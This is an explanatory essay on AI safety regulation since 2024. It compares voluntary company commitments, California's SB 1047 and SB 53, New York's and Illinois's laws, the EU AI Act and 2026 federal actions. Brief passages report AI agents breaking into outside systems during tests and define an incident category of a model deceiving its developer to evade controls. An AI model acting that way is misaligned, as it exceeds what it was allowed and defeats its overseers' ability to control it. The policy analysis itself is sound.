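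Lawfare, a website about law and national security, has published a proposal for a compromise modelled on American finance. American brokers belong to a self-regulatory organisation that writes binding rules, which the government can approve or change. Under a similar system, people who understand the technology would write the rules for AI companies, and the companies could not drop a rule when it became inconvenient. But the industry would write the first draft, and the experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel of regulatory capture.

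## Have voluntary commitments or laws worked better since 2024?

When McCauley and Toner's article appeared in May 2024, most governments were relying on companies' promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, tell governments and each other about risks, and protect model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) from theft. At a summit in Seoul five days before the article, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

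On the same day as the Seoul promises, European Union member states gave final approval to the AI Act, which puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. California legislators were debating a bill called SB 1047.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that the state's attorney general could have sued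 over catastrophic harm.

Supporters of California's AI bill included people who worked at the companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signers included Jan Leike and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Google. Another group of current and former OpenAI employees had already reached a conclusion close to McCauley's in June 2024, writing that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives.

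OpenAI opposed the bill. Its letter quoted a member of Congress who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. This objection was weak, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Critics had a better point about open models. A developer can't switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a duty to build in a shutdown might have discouraged developers from releasing models openly.

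Critics also argued that computing power was the wrong measure of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A small model can be dangerous in the wrong setting, but a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a computing threshold, and the state laws passed since then all use one.

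McCauley does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047. Her husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten, but his support is not evidence of her view. The joint article doesn't establish her position either, because the bill went well beyond the disclosure measures named in the article.

### How well did companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled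 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

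OpenAI got the top score but failed the test most relevant here to McCauley's complaint, on empowering trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection passed that test, which required a company to show publicly that such a team had adequate resources or real authority.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct in either direction. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it scores zero. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. A skipped safety review, like the one before Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, would not lower a score unless the company itself disclosed it. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments. They blame the design of the commitments, since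 the White House created no way to monitor them.

Legislators have since reached a similar view, though without scoring companies. In SB 53, its 2025 law, California's legislature found that the major developers had made it standard practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A New York bill of January 2026 repeats this almost word for word. So the promises did have some effect, because they led developers to write the documents that the new laws require.

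### What is now binding

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised the state to begin by requiring companies to publish information about their systems. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 is much closer than SB 1047 to the transparency and incident tracking that McCauley and Toner had asked for.

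The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

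New York and Illinois have largely copied this design. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new state office add reporting requirements. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

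| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
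| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

In all three states, the heaviest duties, including the framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for the leading companies, but the European fine is large enough to matter to them.

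The states define a reportable incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees the companies will disclose the next such case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the three state laws arguably would not have required a report even of a serious breach. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report a deception only if it already shows greater danger, when governments need reports to learn whether it does. Even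 then, the report need contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. They recommend that companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and that agencies have the power to investigate.

Nobody outside government can yet judge how well the state laws work. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The laws' sponsors, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, already want more. They have called on the companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The agreement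 would be voluntary and would cover the pace of development, which the three states' binding laws do not regulate.

### A model released before its safety review is finished

Suppose a large company releases a new model two weeks before its safety team is due to finish reviewing it, and nobody gets hurt. This resembles the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board that McCauley described in her deposition.

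Under the White House commitments, a company that skips the testing it promised has broken its word, but it faces no penalty, and no agency checks whether it did the testing. Its safety team knows that the testing was skipped, but its directors find out only if somebody tells them.

California's law requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no standard review that every model must pass, so whether the company can legally release a model before its review is complete depends on the framework's terms. If the framework forbids such a release, the company has violated the law and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. If the framework lets the chief executive waive the review, there may be no violation. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

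The transparency report is harder to get around. The company has to publish it by the time of release, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If the report implies that the review was finished, the company risks a second violation for making a misleading statement. An honest report would show a careful reader that the review was unfinished. The incident rules would not help, because an unfinished review is not one of the four kinds of incident that companies must report.

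A member of the safety team could report the violation to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors at least every three months, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. McCauley and her colleagues had nothing like this in 2023. If Altman did mislead Murati about the legal department, she or her staff could have reported it through such a channel, and the report would have reached the directors without passing through him. However, someone still has to come forward, and three months is a long time to wait when the model is already on sale.

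New York also requires a company to follow its own framework and allows larger fines for repeat violations, but its act creates no such channel for employees. Illinois does provide one, and from 2028 auditors there must also report material departures from the framework, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The public could therefore learn of the skipped review even if no employee reported it, though perhaps a year late.

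In Europe the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of its own framework. But Just Security points out that the AI Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. The European AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. It can also ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and the company faces a fine if it refuses. None of the three American states gives a regulator that power. But the European office is small. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* puts the office's enforcement team at 36 people.

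### Federal control without published rules

The US government stopped a release in 2026 without any law written for that purpose. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security reports that it could not lawfully have created one without backing from an existing or new statute.

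Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

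The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank leans left, but critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the government acted against Anthropic without formal testing or agreed thresholds, and that its bad relations with the company made its motive hard to judge. The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have brought model weights under export controls.

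The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and declined to publish it. Withholding the test questions could be justified, since published test details might help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. But those risks don't explain why companies and the public can't see who decides, on what grounds, or how to appeal.

This goes only part of the way towards what McCauley asked for. Officials outside a company overruled it, which her old board managed for only five days. But she and Toner called for regulatory frameworks, and a company can't follow a rule it hasn't seen. The arrangement also makes too much depend on one president, much as McCauley said in her deposition that too much depended on one chief executive. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against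 Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, for only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Companies would also have to warn any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass compatible laws that Congress can later adopt.

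Much of what Lehane proposes matches the position of OpenAI's former directors Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. He concedes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" and wants democratically accountable standards instead. He goes further than they did in 2024 by asking for independent assessment as well as disclosure. Like them, he does not name a regulator or a penalty. He wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but does not say who could order a company to stop.

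Toner and McCauley's warning about loopholes and rules that shield early leaders also applies to OpenAI's proposals. The company's record gives grounds for caution, since Altman asked Congress for government intervention in 2023 but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged Newsom in August 2025 to let compliance with federal or international frameworks count as compliance with state law. That would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but it could also replace a strict state rule with a weaker one.

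The Next Web raises the same suspicion about the 2026 statement. The article argues that OpenAI already does everything on the statement's list, so the rules would cost it far less than they would cost a smaller company. The exemption for small developers partly addresses this concern, but it wouldn't help a mid-sized rival just reaching the frontier. The article also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

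OpenAI's record since then is better than a cynic would predict. Lehane says it has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to back. Lehane attributes the change to the recent jump in what models can do. A company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule, so legislators still have to judge each proposal on its contents.

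The Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's more detailed federal blueprint, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The companies have the models, the data and most of the specialists needed to develop those methods. If Congress made the tests mandatory before public bodies could design their own, OpenAI and its competitors would probably write the standards they had to meet.
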